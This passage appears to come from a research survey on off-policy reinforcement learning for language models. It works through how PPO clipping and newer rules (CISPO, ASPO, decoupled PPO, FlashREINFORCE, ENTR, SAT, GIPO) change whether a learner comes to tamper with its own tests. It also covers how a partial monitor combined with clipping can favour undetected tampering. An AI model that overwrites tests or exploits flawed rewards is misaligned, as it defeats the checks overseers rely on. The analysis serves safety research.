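Schulman and colleagues explain that the minimum in PPO's objective ignores a change in the ratio only when the change would improve the objective. If the learner has already moved past the clipping range in the direction the advantage favors, the sample contributes no gradient. If it has moved the other way, the sample keeps its full gradient. This reasoning assumes that the learner started out as μ. When μ is a different model, a penalized episode may have a ratio of 0.01 only because the learner never tampered much, but PPO still drops the penalty.

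In the running example, with the log's mean reward as the baseline and exact weights, tampering episodes supply a share 1 − μ of the average gradient. Honest episodes supply the remaining μ, because their rewards also differ slightly from the mean. Their ratios are 1.11 in Log A and 0.90 in Log B, inside the band, so PPO keeps them. When PPO drops the tampering episodes, only the share μ is left.

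| Average gradient toward tampering | Log A (μ = 0.1, π = 0.001) | Log B (μ = 0.001, π = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering pays 10, exact weights | 0.00899 | 0.81 |
| Tampering pays 10, PPO | 0.00899 | 0.00081 |
| Tampering pays −10, exact weights | −0.0110 | −0.99 |
| Tampering pays −10, PPO | −0.0011 | −0.99 |

On Log A, the learner gets the correct push toward tampering but only a tenth of the correct push away from it. On Log B, it gets the correct push away from tampering but only a thousandth of the correct push toward it, about an eleventh of what V-trace with a cap of 1 would give.

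According to *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), PPO implementations usually limit very large weights, such as the 100 in Log B, with a second rule called dual clipping. If this rule also sets the gradient to zero beyond its limit, Log B's learner loses nearly all of the penalty too, and its gradient shrinks from −0.99 to −0.00099.

In language models, PPO and GRPO usually apply the clipping rule to each token separately. If clipping removes the gradient from the decisive first token of a rewarded exploit, the learner can still train on the later tokens that complete it.

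### How fast a rare action can grow inside the band

Each new batch comes from a fresh copy of the learner, so the ratios return to 1 and the band starts again from the current probability. If the band held exactly, a rewarded action could grow by a factor of at most 1.2 per sampling round. Tampering with a probability of 0.001 would then need 35 rounds to reach one half:

0.001 × 1.2^34 = 0.49 and 0.001 × 1.2^35 = 0.59

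The way back down, at a factor of 0.8 per round, would take 28 rounds.

A fixed ratio band lets a rare action's probability rise very little in absolute terms. An action with probability 0.001 can gain 0.0002 in the first round, while one with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) pointed out that this can trap a policy in a local optimum when the best action starts out improbable. If the action with the highest reward is tampering, the same limit helps keep the policy from learning to tamper.

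Developers of reasoning models have mostly tried to loosen the upper clipping bound. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University (*DAPO*, 2025) found that their model's responses to some prompts became nearly identical early in training, which they attributed partly to this bound. At ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while the limit for a token with probability 0.9 is 1.08, which it can never reach. The tokens clipped at the upper bound had a mean probability below 0.2. The researchers raised the upper bound to 1.28 but left the lower one at 0.8, because lowering it would let training drive the probabilities of rare tokens to zero. With this change, their system's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 36 to 38.

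With DAPO's bounds, the probability of tampering could rise from 0.001 to 0.5 in 26 rounds, and falling back to 0.001 would still take 28. Lyu and colleagues used the same two bounds in all their runs with exploitable judges, so we can't tell from those runs how much the bounds affect the speed of exploitation.

*DCPO* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) goes much further by limiting (r − 1)π instead of r − 1, so the permitted ratio grows as the old probability falls, up to a maximum of 10. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 38.8 on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 samples per problem, compared with 32.1 for GRPO. *BandPO* (2026) also makes the interval depend on the action's probability, but derives it from a limit on the divergence between the two policies. Yao and colleagues kept a fixed band and widened it to between 0.4 and 3. Training sped up and stayed stable, except in a stress test where all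 the data came from the initial model.

| Clipping rule | Rounds for tampering to go from 0.1% to 50% |
|---|---|
| PPO, upper bound 1.2 | 35 |
| DAPO, upper bound 1.28 | 26 |
| Widened band, upper bound 3 | 6 |
| DCPO with a limit of 0.2, for illustration | 6 |

The widened-band variant also left out the importance weight. This makes little difference when ratios are near 1, but on Log A it brings back the unweighted gradient of 0.81.

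### Why the band does not hold

These counts illustrate the rule but do not limit what PPO can do. On the first update after sampling, the learner and μ are the same, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. A large learning rate can therefore carry a ratio well past 1.2 in that update. But with the running example's step size of 0.1, a learner that starts at 0.001 needs about 185 updates on the same batch to reach the bound, so at first the weak gradient, not clipping, keeps tampering rare.

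Clipping also removes only the clipped sample's own gradient. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) proves that a ratio already outside the clipping range moves farther out after a small enough step if the gradient of the whole batch points that way. Other samples with similar gradients can cause this, and so can momentum from earlier steps. In a million samples from the paper's benchmark tasks, the condition held for 25% to 45%, depending on the task. Ratios exceeded 4 on almost all the tasks, although the bound was 1.2. If the probability of tampering grew by a factor of 4 per round, it would rise from 0.001 to one half within five rounds.

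Two tampering episodes that overwrite the same test file in slightly different ways probably have similar gradients. PPO could clip the first episode and still make it more likely by updating on the second.

The band also doesn't constrain actions missing from the batch. A batch without tampering has no tampering ratio to clip, so if training on aggressive but legitimate edits to a code base also made the model more likely to edit tests, clipping of this kind would not respond until a tampering episode appeared. Wang, He and colleagues show that with three or more actions, the divergence between the old and new policies can be infinite even while the sampled action's ratio stays inside the band. They propose a rule that pulls a ratio back once it leaves the band, and a trigger based on divergence instead of the ratio.

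*Back to Basics* (2024) found that PPO clipped less than 5% of the loss per batch on average when training on human feedback. Turning clipping off slightly improved performance. The policy changed so slowly between updates that the data came from nearly the same policy that was being trained.

### "Wait" and "However" in MiniMax-M1

Clipping matters more when a system makes many updates per batch. The AI company MiniMax made 16 in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). Its model failed to develop long chains of reasoning under GRPO, and the company traced the problem to clipping through controlled comparisons. The base model gave low probabilities to words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha", which often mark a point where the model reconsiders its reasoning. After the first update on a batch, the ratios for these words tended to be so high that PPO's rule clipped them out, and the words contributed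 nothing to later updates on that batch. MiniMax found that DAPO's higher bound helped less in its setup.

MiniMax's remedy, CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization), uses the gradient

min(r, cap) A ∇log π(a)

for each token. The weight stops growing at the cap, as in V-trace, but the token always keeps its gradient. MiniMax set no lower limit on the weight. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with CISPO, DAPO and GRPO on the same mathematics data, and CISPO matched DAPO's score on AIME 2024 in half as many steps. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a later comparison by Khatri and colleagues found that CISPO had the best final performance among the methods of the preceding year.

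The cap varies between implementations. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which trains language models to bargain, uses 5. With that cap, the four cases look quite different from PPO's:

| Tampering episode | Exact weight | PPO | CISPO, cap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded, ratio 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rewarded, ratio 100 | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Penalized, ratio 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Penalized, ratio 100 | 100 | 100 | 5 |

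CISPO's weight does not depend on the sign of the advantage. On Log A it gives the exact gradient whether tampering is rewarded or penalized, so it keeps the penalty that PPO mostly loses. On Log B it gives 0.041 when the reward for tampering is 10 and −0.050 when it is −10, about a twentieth of the exact value in both cases. For a learner that has come to favor tampering, CISPO's gradient toward tampering is about 50 times PPO's, and its gradient away from tampering is about a twentieth of PPO's.

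The same arithmetic applies within a batch. Suppose the first of 16 updates raises a rewarded tampering token's ratio above 1.28. DAPO's rule would stop reinforcing that token for the other 15 updates unless the ratio fell back, while CISPO would keep reinforcing it with a weight that rises to the cap. Neither rule distinguishes "Wait" from a command that opens the test file, because both are tokens with a low starting probability and a positive advantage.

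CISPO can be less stable than clipping when the data are old. In *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics, using responses from a copy of the model that was updated only once every 64 steps. With CISPO, training accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply at 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. A variant of GRPO with clipping learned more slowly but did not collapse. A developer who expects stale data therefore has a reason unrelated to tampering to keep clipping.

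### Reversed ratios for rewarded tokens

CISPO restores gradients at high ratios, whereas Wang, Liu and colleagues are concerned with low ones. If the old policy gave a token in a successful response a probability of 0.9 and the learner now gives it 0.1, PPO weights the token by 1/9. This is the correct importance weight, but GRPO gives all tokens in a response the same advantage, so only the ratio makes some tokens' updates larger than others'. They argue that this weighting is backwards for rewarded tokens, because those whose probability has fallen get small updates and those whose probability has risen get large ones. They consider the direction of the weighting right for penalized tokens.

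They first removed the ratios altogether, which left final accuracy about the same and made training smoother. They then replaced the ratios of rewarded tokens with the average ratio of the response, and accuracy improved. Their full method, ASPO, weights each rewarded token by 1/r, so the token in the example gets a weight of 9. ASPO keeps PPO's rule that a rewarded token loses its gradient when its ratio is above the upper bound. It caps very large 1/r weights but lets those tokens keep their gradients. For Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 65.7% with ASPO and 63.3% with GRPO. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two coding benchmarks, it was 31.0% with ASPO and 26.8% with GRPO.

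This rule is the most dangerous so far for Log A, because the learner would train hardest on the tampering it was least likely to do itself. A rewarded tampering episode with a ratio of 0.01 gets a weight of 100 instead of 0.01. Without the cap, the average gradient would be about 81, which is 9,000 times the exact value and 100 times the value without weights. A cap of 10 would still leave it 900 times too large.

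Wang, Liu and colleagues trained on responses from recent copies of the learner, where such ratios should be rare. In their GRPO runs, the average ratio over a response was about 1.0004. If the learner gives a token less probability than the copy that sampled it, it has usually lost probability it had a few updates earlier, so "catching up" is a fair description. When the data is another model's log, the learner may never have had that probability, and it would learn a new behavior under the same rule.

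### Clipping with noisy rewards

Because clipping depends on the sign of the advantage, noise in the reward does not average out. In a simple case from Bai, Yao and Zhang, a token's ratio is above the upper bound and its advantage is +σ or −σ with equal probability. Without clipping, the average update is zero. PPO discards the positive updates and keeps the negative ones, so the average becomes −σ/2 before multiplying by the importance weight. Clipping also reduces the variance to a quarter of its unclipped value, which is one reason to use it. By the same calculation, a token below the lower bound gets an average push of +σ/2, so in both cases noise moves the learner back toward μ.

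An unreliable monitor is a realistic source of such noise. Let tampering pay 10 if the monitor misses it and −10 if the monitor catches it. In Log A, suppose the monitor catches 80% of tampering episodes. Tampering then pays −6 on average and honest work pays 1, and the exact gradient is −0.0070, away from tampering. But the learner's ratio for tampering is 0.01, so PPO drops every episode that was caught and keeps every episode that was missed. The missed episodes contribute 0.0019 and the honest ones −0.0007, for a total of

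0.0019 − 0.0007 = 0.0012

The learner moves toward tampering even though tampering loses reward. It continues until its tampering rate reaches 8%, where the ratio is 0.8 and penalized samples contribute to the gradient again. This takes about 8,000 updates with a step size of 0.1 and a fixed log. With exact weights, a monitor that catches more than 45% of tampering turns this learner away from it, but with PPO the monitor has to catch about 91%. CISPO would give the exact gradient here, because none of the ratios reaches its cap.

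The reverse happens in log B. If the monitor catches only 1% of tampering, tampering still earns an average reward of 9.8, and the exact gradient toward it is 0.79. PPO drops the missed episodes and keeps the caught ones at a weight of 100, so its gradient is −0.009. The learner tampers less until its rate is close to the log's 0.1%. In both logs, PPO with a mixed signal moves the learner's tampering rate toward that of the policy that generated the data. This helps if that policy seldom tampers but is harmful if tampering is common.

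The bias may also favor common behavior over rare behavior. A rare token's ratio can exceed PPO's clipping limit of 1.2, so the token can get the downward push. A token that starts with a probability of 0.9 never does, because its ratio can't exceed 1.11. Shao and colleagues suggested that this kind of bias explains why some models improve at mathematics even when their rewards are random, but Chen and colleagues disputed it. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show that the gains also depend on which model is trained. They trained two checkpoints of the same model on identical responses with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint gained 4.5 percentage points on average and the earlier one 0.6. With a second set of responses, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. The size of the clipping bias in real training therefore remains unsettled.

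Bai, Yao and Zhang replace clipping with a penalty subtracted from each token's advantage. The penalty grows as the learner raises the probabilities of that token and later ones above their values under a recent reference policy. Their 8-billion-parameter model reached 50% training accuracy after about 200 updates, compared with about 640 for GRPO. With their recommended settings, however, a single token can add at most 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.015, to the penalty. A lone rewarded response in a group of eight has an advantage of 0.875, even without dividing by the standard deviation. If an exploit depends on one token, the penalty for making that token more likely is therefore negligible, whereas a change spread over hundreds of tokens could incur a penalty of several points.

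### From reasoning tokens to tampering tokens

The language-model experiments on clipping scored answers to mathematics and coding problems and were not designed to measure tampering or the exploitation of flawed rewards. But PPO and CISPO weight tampering tokens the same way as any others, because both compute a token's weight only from its ratio and advantage. If a rewarded tampering token has a ratio of 3, PPO gives it no gradient, while CISPO with a cap of 5 gives it a weight of 3.

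It is less clear whether tampering tokens reach such ratios in practice. "Wait" appears in many responses to many prompts, so many samples raise its probability together. The first token of a rare exploit may appear only once in a batch, and one sample may not push its ratio past the upper bound. Tampering could also begin with a common token, such as the start of an ordinary file edit, whose ratio never gets near that bound.

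A researcher could compare PPO, DAPO and CISPO directly in Countdown-Code, an environment where a model can overwrite its own test. Each run would start from the same fine-tuned model. The researcher would record the ratio of the first token that differs between an honest edit and a tampering one, and note when tampering starts to rise sharply. With one update per fresh batch, the three rules should behave alike, because every ratio is 1. With 16 updates, the rise should come earlier under CISPO if clipping was suppressing tampering. In a second comparison, the researcher could train on another model's log, penalizing most of its tampering and rewarding the rest, to test whether PPO raises the learner's tampering rate while CISPO lowers it.

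## Stale rollouts in asynchronous training of language models

PPO's clipping rule depends on how far the learner has moved from the policy that generated the data. In large training runs, that policy is often an older copy of the learner. The training system, as well as the algorithm, affects how old that copy is.

### Rollout workers and a trainer

In synchronous training, a system generates a batch of rollouts, waits for the slowest one to finish, scores them all, updates the model and starts again. Generation takes up much of each training step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) cites measurements of about 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, more than 90%. Its own measurements on shorter responses gave 49% to 58%. Many machines sit idle while a few very long responses finish.

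Asynchronous systems avoid the wait by dividing the work much as IMPALA does. Rollout workers generate responses continuously, and a trainer periodically sends them new weights. If a worker generates a response with version 100 of the weights and the trainer is at version 108 when it uses that response, the rollout has a staleness, or policy lag, of 8.

Some systems also replace the weights while the model is still writing a response, so one response can come from several versions of the model. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios*, found that importance ratios jump at the point where the weights change. A coding agent could open a test file under one version and overwrite it under the next. To compute correct ratios for such a run, the system has to store each token's probability when it samples the token.

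AReaL, an asynchronous system from 2025, limited staleness by restricting how far generation could run ahead of training and by using older rollouts first. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs several versions of the weights side by side, so that each response comes from a single version. It retires the oldest version only after all its rollouts have gone to the trainer, which caps staleness at K. The delivery company Meituan used DORA to train a model with about 500 billion parameters on thousands of processors, and generated rollouts up to 6.2 times as fast as with synchronous training.

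Looser limits on staleness keep more machines busy but slow learning per update. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with different limits, and early progress was slowest with the largest limit, 8. They also separated the lag that builds up while a rollout is being generated from the lag while it waits for the trainer. Each update adds one version of lag to every waiting rollout. Their method discards surplus rollouts when too many are waiting, and matched the accuracy of synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time.

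Discarding rollouts can change the share of exploits in the training data. Hu, Liu and colleagues describe systems that start more responses than they need and drop those still running once enough have finished. Suppose 1% of responses are exploits, all of them short. Dropping the slowest fifth of responses raises the exploits' share to 1.25%, although the policy has not changed. Importance ratios do not correct this, because they compare two policies' probabilities for a response and do not include the chance that the system keeps it.

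### Engine mismatch and staleness

The ratio can differ from 1 even with no lag. Rollout workers use an inference engine built for speed, while the trainer uses different software. The two programs can give the same token different probabilities with identical weights, because they round numbers differently or do the calculations in a different order. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few subnetworks, the two programs can also choose different subnetworks for the same token.

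Let μ be the probability with which the inference engine sampled the token, π_old the trainer's probability for it at the same weights, and π the current learner's probability. The importance ratio then splits exactly into two factors:

π/μ = (π_old/μ) × (π/π_old)

The factor π_old/μ is the engine mismatch and π/π_old is the staleness. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* measured both in small Qwen3 models. With the sampler's weights compressed to 8-bit numbers, the engine mismatch stayed at about 0.02 per token on a natural-log scale. The staleness kept growing while the sampler's weights stayed fixed. Over a long response, the engine mismatch added up to 8.9, which changes the response's probability by a factor of about 7,000. A whole-episode weight can therefore be far from 1 even on fresh data.

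Engine mismatch affects improbable tokens most, because a small absolute difference can be large relative to a tiny probability. In Zhao and colleagues' model, the typical relative error for a token with probability q is proportional to √((1 − q)/q), which makes it about 95 times as large at a probability of 0.001 as at 0.9. The first token of a rare tampering action may therefore have a ratio far from 1 even when the learner's behavior has not changed.

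Ordinary PPO uses one ratio both to correct for old data and to limit the size of the update. Decoupled PPO separates these tasks by adding a third policy, π_prox, usually a recent snapshot of the learner. Bai and colleagues trace the idea to work by Hilton and colleagues in 2022 and name AReaL among the systems that adopted it. With r = π/π_prox, the objective for each token is

(π_prox/μ) × min(r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

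The factor π_prox/μ corrects for the age of the data, and clipping the ratio r = π/π_prox limits only how far the learner moves from the recent snapshot π_prox. As long as r stays inside the clipping band, the two factors multiply to π/μ, the exact token weight. If the snapshot is the learner just before the update, r starts at 1 no matter how old the rollout is.

Decoupled PPO treats stale exploits differently from ordinary PPO. On Log A, it keeps the penalty that ordinary PPO drops, so the gradient away from tampering has its exact value of −0.0110 instead of −0.0011. On Log B, it keeps the reinforcement that ordinary PPO blocks, with a weight of 100 unless the system caps π_prox/μ.

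### An exploit spreads, then stops paying

The figures in this part come from calculation with the running example, not from observation of a real pipeline.

While an exploit is spreading, the learner tampers more often than the older copy that generated its data, as in Log B, but the ratios are much smaller than 100. With a constant lag of eight updates, a step size of 0.1 and the exact gradient, the ratio of a tampering episode is 1.01 when the learner tampers 0.1% of the time. It rises to 1.2 at a tampering rate of about 3%, 1.6 at 10%, and about 2.6 at 50%.

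Language models can change faster than this. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the share of responses containing "midnight" grew by an average of 21% per step until it reached half. At that rate, a rollout eight updates old would have a ratio of about 4.7.

If the system clips the ratio between the learner and the sampling policy at 1.2, it stops reinforcing tampering episodes once the learner's rate passes about 3%. If this bound held exactly, tampering could grow by only a factor of 1.2 every eight updates, so going from 10% to 50% would take about 70 updates, compared with about 15 under the exact gradient. As in ordinary PPO, updates from other samples could push the ratio past the bound and shorten the delay. Capping the weight at 2 would have a milder effect, reducing a ratio of 4.7 by more than half but leaving a ratio of 1.6 unchanged.

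The delay depends on stale data. With a lag of one update, the ratio at a tampering rate of 10% is only 1.07, so neither rule has any effect. A developer who tightens the staleness limit to speed up learning may therefore also speed up the spread of an exploit.

Suppose the developers repair the environment when the learner is tampering half the time. For simplicity, assume the next eight batches all come from a copy that also tampered half the time. If the system keeps the original rewards, tampering in those batches still earns a reward of 10. If it rescores the batches under a new rule that penalizes tampering, tampering earns −10. The table shows the learner's tampering rate after the eight batches, with the log's mean reward as the baseline.

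| Weighting | Old rewards kept | Rollouts rescored, tampering pays −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 82% | 15% |
| PPO, clipped relative to the sampling policy | 61% | 37% |
| No weights | 86% | 10% |

PPO stops the learner after two updates in both cases. This is useful when the rollouts keep their old rewards, because the learner would otherwise keep learning from an exploit that no longer works. It is harmful when the system has rescored the rollouts, because the learner's tampering rate then stays at 37% until rollouts from a newer copy arrive. After the two updates, the learner tampers less often than the sampling policy, as in Log A, so the ratio of a tampering episode is below 0.8 and PPO drops the penalty. The ratio of an honest episode is above 1.2, so PPO drops its reward as well.

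With a staleness limit of K, the trainer will have used or discarded all the rollouts collected before the repair within about K updates. The developers could also empty the queue when they repair the environment. Correct importance weights would not replace that step, because they adjust for which policy acted but don't correct the outdated reward.

### Recomputed denominators

Developers who discover tampering might instead restore an earlier checkpoint. If that checkpoint tampers in one episode in a thousand, but the queue still holds rollouts from a copy that tampered in one in ten, the data is the same as Log A. With the logged probabilities in the denominator, each tampering episode has a weight of 0.01. Eight batches with the old reward raise the learner's tampering rate only from 0.100% to 0.101%.

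An implementation can lose this protection by recomputing the ratio's denominator from a recent snapshot of the trainer, which amounts to decoupled PPO without the factor π_prox/μ. The snapshot and the learner are nearly identical, so the ratio is close to 1 for every episode, however old. Clipping doesn't help, because it depends on the same ratio. The gradient on Log A returns to its unweighted value of 0.81, and the same eight batches raise the tampering rate to 0.19%.

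If the trainer computes the denominator of the importance weight from the sampler's old weights, the result accounts for staleness and misses only the mismatch between the inference engine and the trainer. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead stores the probability that the inference engine used, because recomputing it in the trainer may give a different number.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch* compared several denominators on stale data. The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B to play the arithmetic game Countdown for 40 steps while the sampler kept its initial weights. Before training, the model solved 8.2% of test problems. They measured how much each trained model's predictions differed from those of a model trained on fresh data, as a multiple of the difference between two fresh-data runs.

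| Method | Deviation from fresh-data training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training on fresh data | 1.0 | 46.5% |
| No weights | 345 | 0.2% |
| PPO, denominator from the trainer before each batch | 699 | 0.0% |
| The same without clipping | 534 | 0.0% |
| Logged probabilities, weights capped at 2 | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| DLC, denominator from the sampler's weights | 1.9 | 31.7% |

DLC, the researchers' own method, clips the staleness factor, corrects separately for engine mismatch, and refreshes the sampler when the importance weights become too uneven. They did not test PPO with only the denominator changed to use the sampler's weights, leaving out these additions. The two PPO variants in the table also made four updates per batch, which probably contributed to their failure. When the denominator came from the trainer's latest weights, clipping did not prevent training from failing, which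 is consistent with the calculation for Log A.

### FlashREINFORCE admits or rejects whole responses

The experiments on stale data in this section measured accuracy, task success or deviation from fresh-data training, and none reports how often a model tampered or exploited a flawed reward. Lyu, Khalifa and Deng and their colleagues did measure exploitation, but on fresh responses. The effects on exploits described below are therefore calculated from each method's update rule.

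FlashREINFORCE samples one response per prompt and uses the mean reward of the whole batch as the baseline, so the trainer does not have to wait for a group of responses to the same prompt. It weights each token by its exact ratio to the logged probability, without clipping. To limit staleness, it rejects a response if the learner's token probabilities have moved too far on average since generation. For each token, with sampling probability p and current probability q, the method computes

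d = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It keeps the response only if the average of d over all tokens is at most a threshold δ, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.01 in the experiments.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 6,000 updates at a lag of about four. Its average accuracy on two years of the AIME mathematics competition rose from 21.7% to 33.7%. Without the threshold for rejecting whole responses, accuracy reached 30.6%. A 30-billion-parameter model trained stably for 1,450 updates at a lag of eight. In another test, a run that applied the same threshold to individual tokens collapsed by step 1,237, while the run that rejected whole responses was still stable after 2,160 steps. The researchers explain that removing a token from the loss does not remove its influence on the text that follows.

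They also tested the importance weights and the threshold together on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. After 40 training steps, the model succeeded on 81.0% of tasks in familiar settings and 77.6% in new ones. Without both corrections, it succeeded on 35.0% and 27.6%.

A long exploit with one decisive token would usually stay below the threshold. If the sampling policy starts tampering with probability 0.001 and the learner with probability 0.1, as in Log B, d is about 0.1 for that token. When no other token has changed, the average over a 500-token response is 0.0002, well below the strictest threshold of 0.001. With Log A's probabilities the average is 0.0007, which is also below it. The decisive token then gets its exact weight, 100 in Log B or 0.01 in Log A, whether the exploit was rewarded or penalized. Log B's learner can therefore reinforce a rewarded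 exploit much faster than under PPO, but it also keeps the penalty if a monitor catches the exploit.

Shorter exploits can fail the same test. Over 20 tokens, the averages are 0.005 for Log B and 0.018 for Log A, so a threshold of 0.01 would keep Log B's exploit and reject Log A's. For responses that pass, FlashREINFORCE divides each token's contribution by the length of the response, so a decisive token counts 25 times as much in a 20-token response as in a 500-token one.

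### Entropy-normalized filtering up to 30 versions of lag

The method of Zhao and colleagues, ENTR (Entropy-Normalized Trust Region), filters individual tokens. Its threshold depends on the policy's entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and close to zero when the policy is nearly certain. The method removes a token from the update if

(log π/μ)²/(H + ε) > τ

Here H is the sampling policy's entropy at that position, ε is a small constant and τ sets how strict the filter is. Large changes in the ratio are common at positions where the policy is uncertain, and may reflect useful exploration. Zhao and colleagues attribute large ratios at positions where the policy is nearly certain mainly to engine mismatch, which is greatest for improbable tokens.

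They tested the method on search tasks and mathematics, using the same training setup for every asynchronous method. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult web research questions, a 30-billion-parameter model reached 37.3% with ENTR, 28.9% with plain asynchronous GRPO and 38.6% with synchronous GRPO. They also tested each half of the change separately, starting from a filter with one fixed threshold, which scored 32.5%. Keeping more tokens at uncertain positions raised that score to 35.1%, and instead removing more at near-certain positions raised it to 34.7%.

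In a test of how much lag the method could tolerate, the number of updates between a response's last token and its use in training ranged from 1 to 30. Mathematics training remained stable at every lag tested, but the reward fell as the lag increased. In a separate speed comparison, each training step took 515 seconds with ENTR and 1,356 seconds with synchronous GRPO.

This filter could remove the first token of a rare exploit as noise. If the sampling policy has one honest continuation and tampers with probability 0.001, the entropy at that position is only 0.008. Ignoring the small constant ε, a ratio of 1.5 there gets a score about 250 times as high as the same ratio at an entropy of 2. The filter could therefore remove the token even if its ratio had changed because the learner was adopting the exploit.

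This would slow the exploit's spread, but the filter does not depend on the sign of the advantage, so it would remove penalties for the exploit too. It would also leave the exploit's later tokens in the update if their ratios had stayed near 1. As with token-level clipping, the learner could become better at finishing the exploit without becoming more likely to start it. Zhao and colleagues did not examine which behaviors the removed tokens belonged to.

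### A narrower band for the most mismatched tokens

Instead of removing tokens, SAT (Staleness-Adaptive Trust Region) narrows PPO's clipping band for tokens whose ratios are unusually far from 1. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) take the 90th percentile of |log π/μ| in each batch, q. For a token with a larger value, u, they multiply the width of the band by

1/(1 + (u/q)²)

They narrow only the side the ratio is already on. If a token's ratio is twice as far from 1 on the log scale as the 90th percentile, its allowance shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04.

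Yang, Shi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics. They sent new weights to the rollout workers either after every update or after every eight updates. The table gives each run's accuracy on AIME 2024 at its best checkpoint, averaged over eight attempts per problem. "Routing replay" means the trainer sends each token through the same subnetworks as the inference engine, which reduces the engine mismatch.

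| Method | Lag 1 | Lag 8 |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 32.25% | 31.46% |
| GSPO with SAT | 34.17% | 32.71% |
| GSPO with routing replay | 34.00% | 33.13% |
| GSPO with SAT and routing replay | 35.83% | 34.79% |

The combined method was best at both lags, but routing replay accounts for part of its lead. Adding SAT to GSPO with routing replay raised accuracy by 1.8 points at a lag of 1 and 1.7 at a lag of 8. These gains are small for a benchmark of 30 problems. The difference in stability may matter more in practice, since plain GSPO and plain GRPO both collapsed late in training at a lag of 8.

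Because SAT keeps PPO's dependence on the sign of the advantage, it strengthens both effects calculated for the lagging pipeline. In a token-level version where the 90th percentile is 0.05, a penalized exploit token with a ratio of 0.9 would keep its gradient under ordinary PPO, but SAT's lower bound for that token is about 0.96, so the penalty no longer has any gradient. A rewarded exploit token with a ratio of 1.1 would lose its gradient for the same reason. SAT would therefore begin to slow a spreading exploit earlier, but it would also slow the learner's recovery if the developers rescored old rollouts. At ratios of 0.01 and 100, SAT gives the same gradients as PPO because both ratios are already far outside the ordinary band.

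### GIPO and the samples that clipping leaves without effect

Clipping can waste much of a very old dataset. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GIPO*, studied this in simulated robot control, where collecting new episodes is expensive. They multiply each importance ratio by a factor that falls smoothly as the ratio moves away from 1 in either direction:

weight = (π/μ) × exp(−½ (log(π/μ)/σ)²)

The parameter σ controls how quickly the factor falls. Unlike PPO's clipping, the formula never sets a gradient exactly to zero and does not depend on whether the episode was rewarded or penalized.

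Lu and colleagues created fresh and stale data by changing how many simulated robots supplied one replay buffer. On Meta-World, a set of object-handling tasks, they used 16 robots in the fresh setting and two in the stale setting. Toward the end of training, 88% of samples in the stale setting were at least 10,000 policy versions old, compared with none in the fresh setting. In the fresh setting, 95% of ratios lay within a factor of about 1.1 of 1, compared with a factor of about 4.3 in the stale setting.

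GIPO earned higher returns than PPO on the tasks shown when the data was stale, and the gap was smaller when the data was fresh. A larger test with a seven-billion-parameter robot model showed a similar pattern. On one task examined more closely, PPO left more samples with almost no effect on the update than the smooth weights did. Removing clipping altogether led to large policy changes and low returns. Each learning curve came from a single run, so the size of GIPO's advantage is uncertain.

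For tampering, GIPO gives quite different results at moderate and extreme ratios. The table uses σ = 1, the setting for Meta-World. The ratio of 2.6 matches the peak while the exploit spreads at a lag of eight, and 0.38 matches the sixth update after the repair under exact weights.

| Tampering episode | Exact weight | PPO, clipped relative to the sampling policy | GIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded, ratio 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 | 1.65 |
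| Penalized, ratio 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Rewarded, ratio 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Penalized, ratio 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0000002 |

At moderate staleness, GIPO restores most of the reinforcement that PPO removes while an exploit spreads, and most of the penalty that PPO removes after a repair. For Log A and Log B, it has almost no effect in either direction. GIPO gives a penalized episode with a ratio of 100 a weight of only 0.0025, whereas PPO without a further limit would give it a weight of 100. GIPO would therefore fail to correct a learner that tampered far more often than the policy that generated its replay buffer, even if every logged tampering episode carried a penalty.

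### Changes that old rollouts do not reveal

All these methods change how much a logged token counts, so they can respond only to behavior that appears in the log. The mismatch study found collapses that began outside the log. When its researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with DLC but never refreshed the sampler, two of three runs ended below the model's initial accuracy. The collapsed models still looked normal on text from the old sampler. On their own responses, about 90% of the measured difference from the initial policy came from tokens that policy had given a probability below one in a thousand.

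DLC prevented these collapses by refreshing the sampler whenever the effective sample size of the token weights fell below half the batch. Each run needed only one refresh in 40 steps, and the models reached an average accuracy of 51.9%, compared with 57.6% for training on fresh data. Without refreshes, importance weighting with a cap of 2 began to drift away from fresh-data training at step 11, when its effective sample size fell below half the batch.

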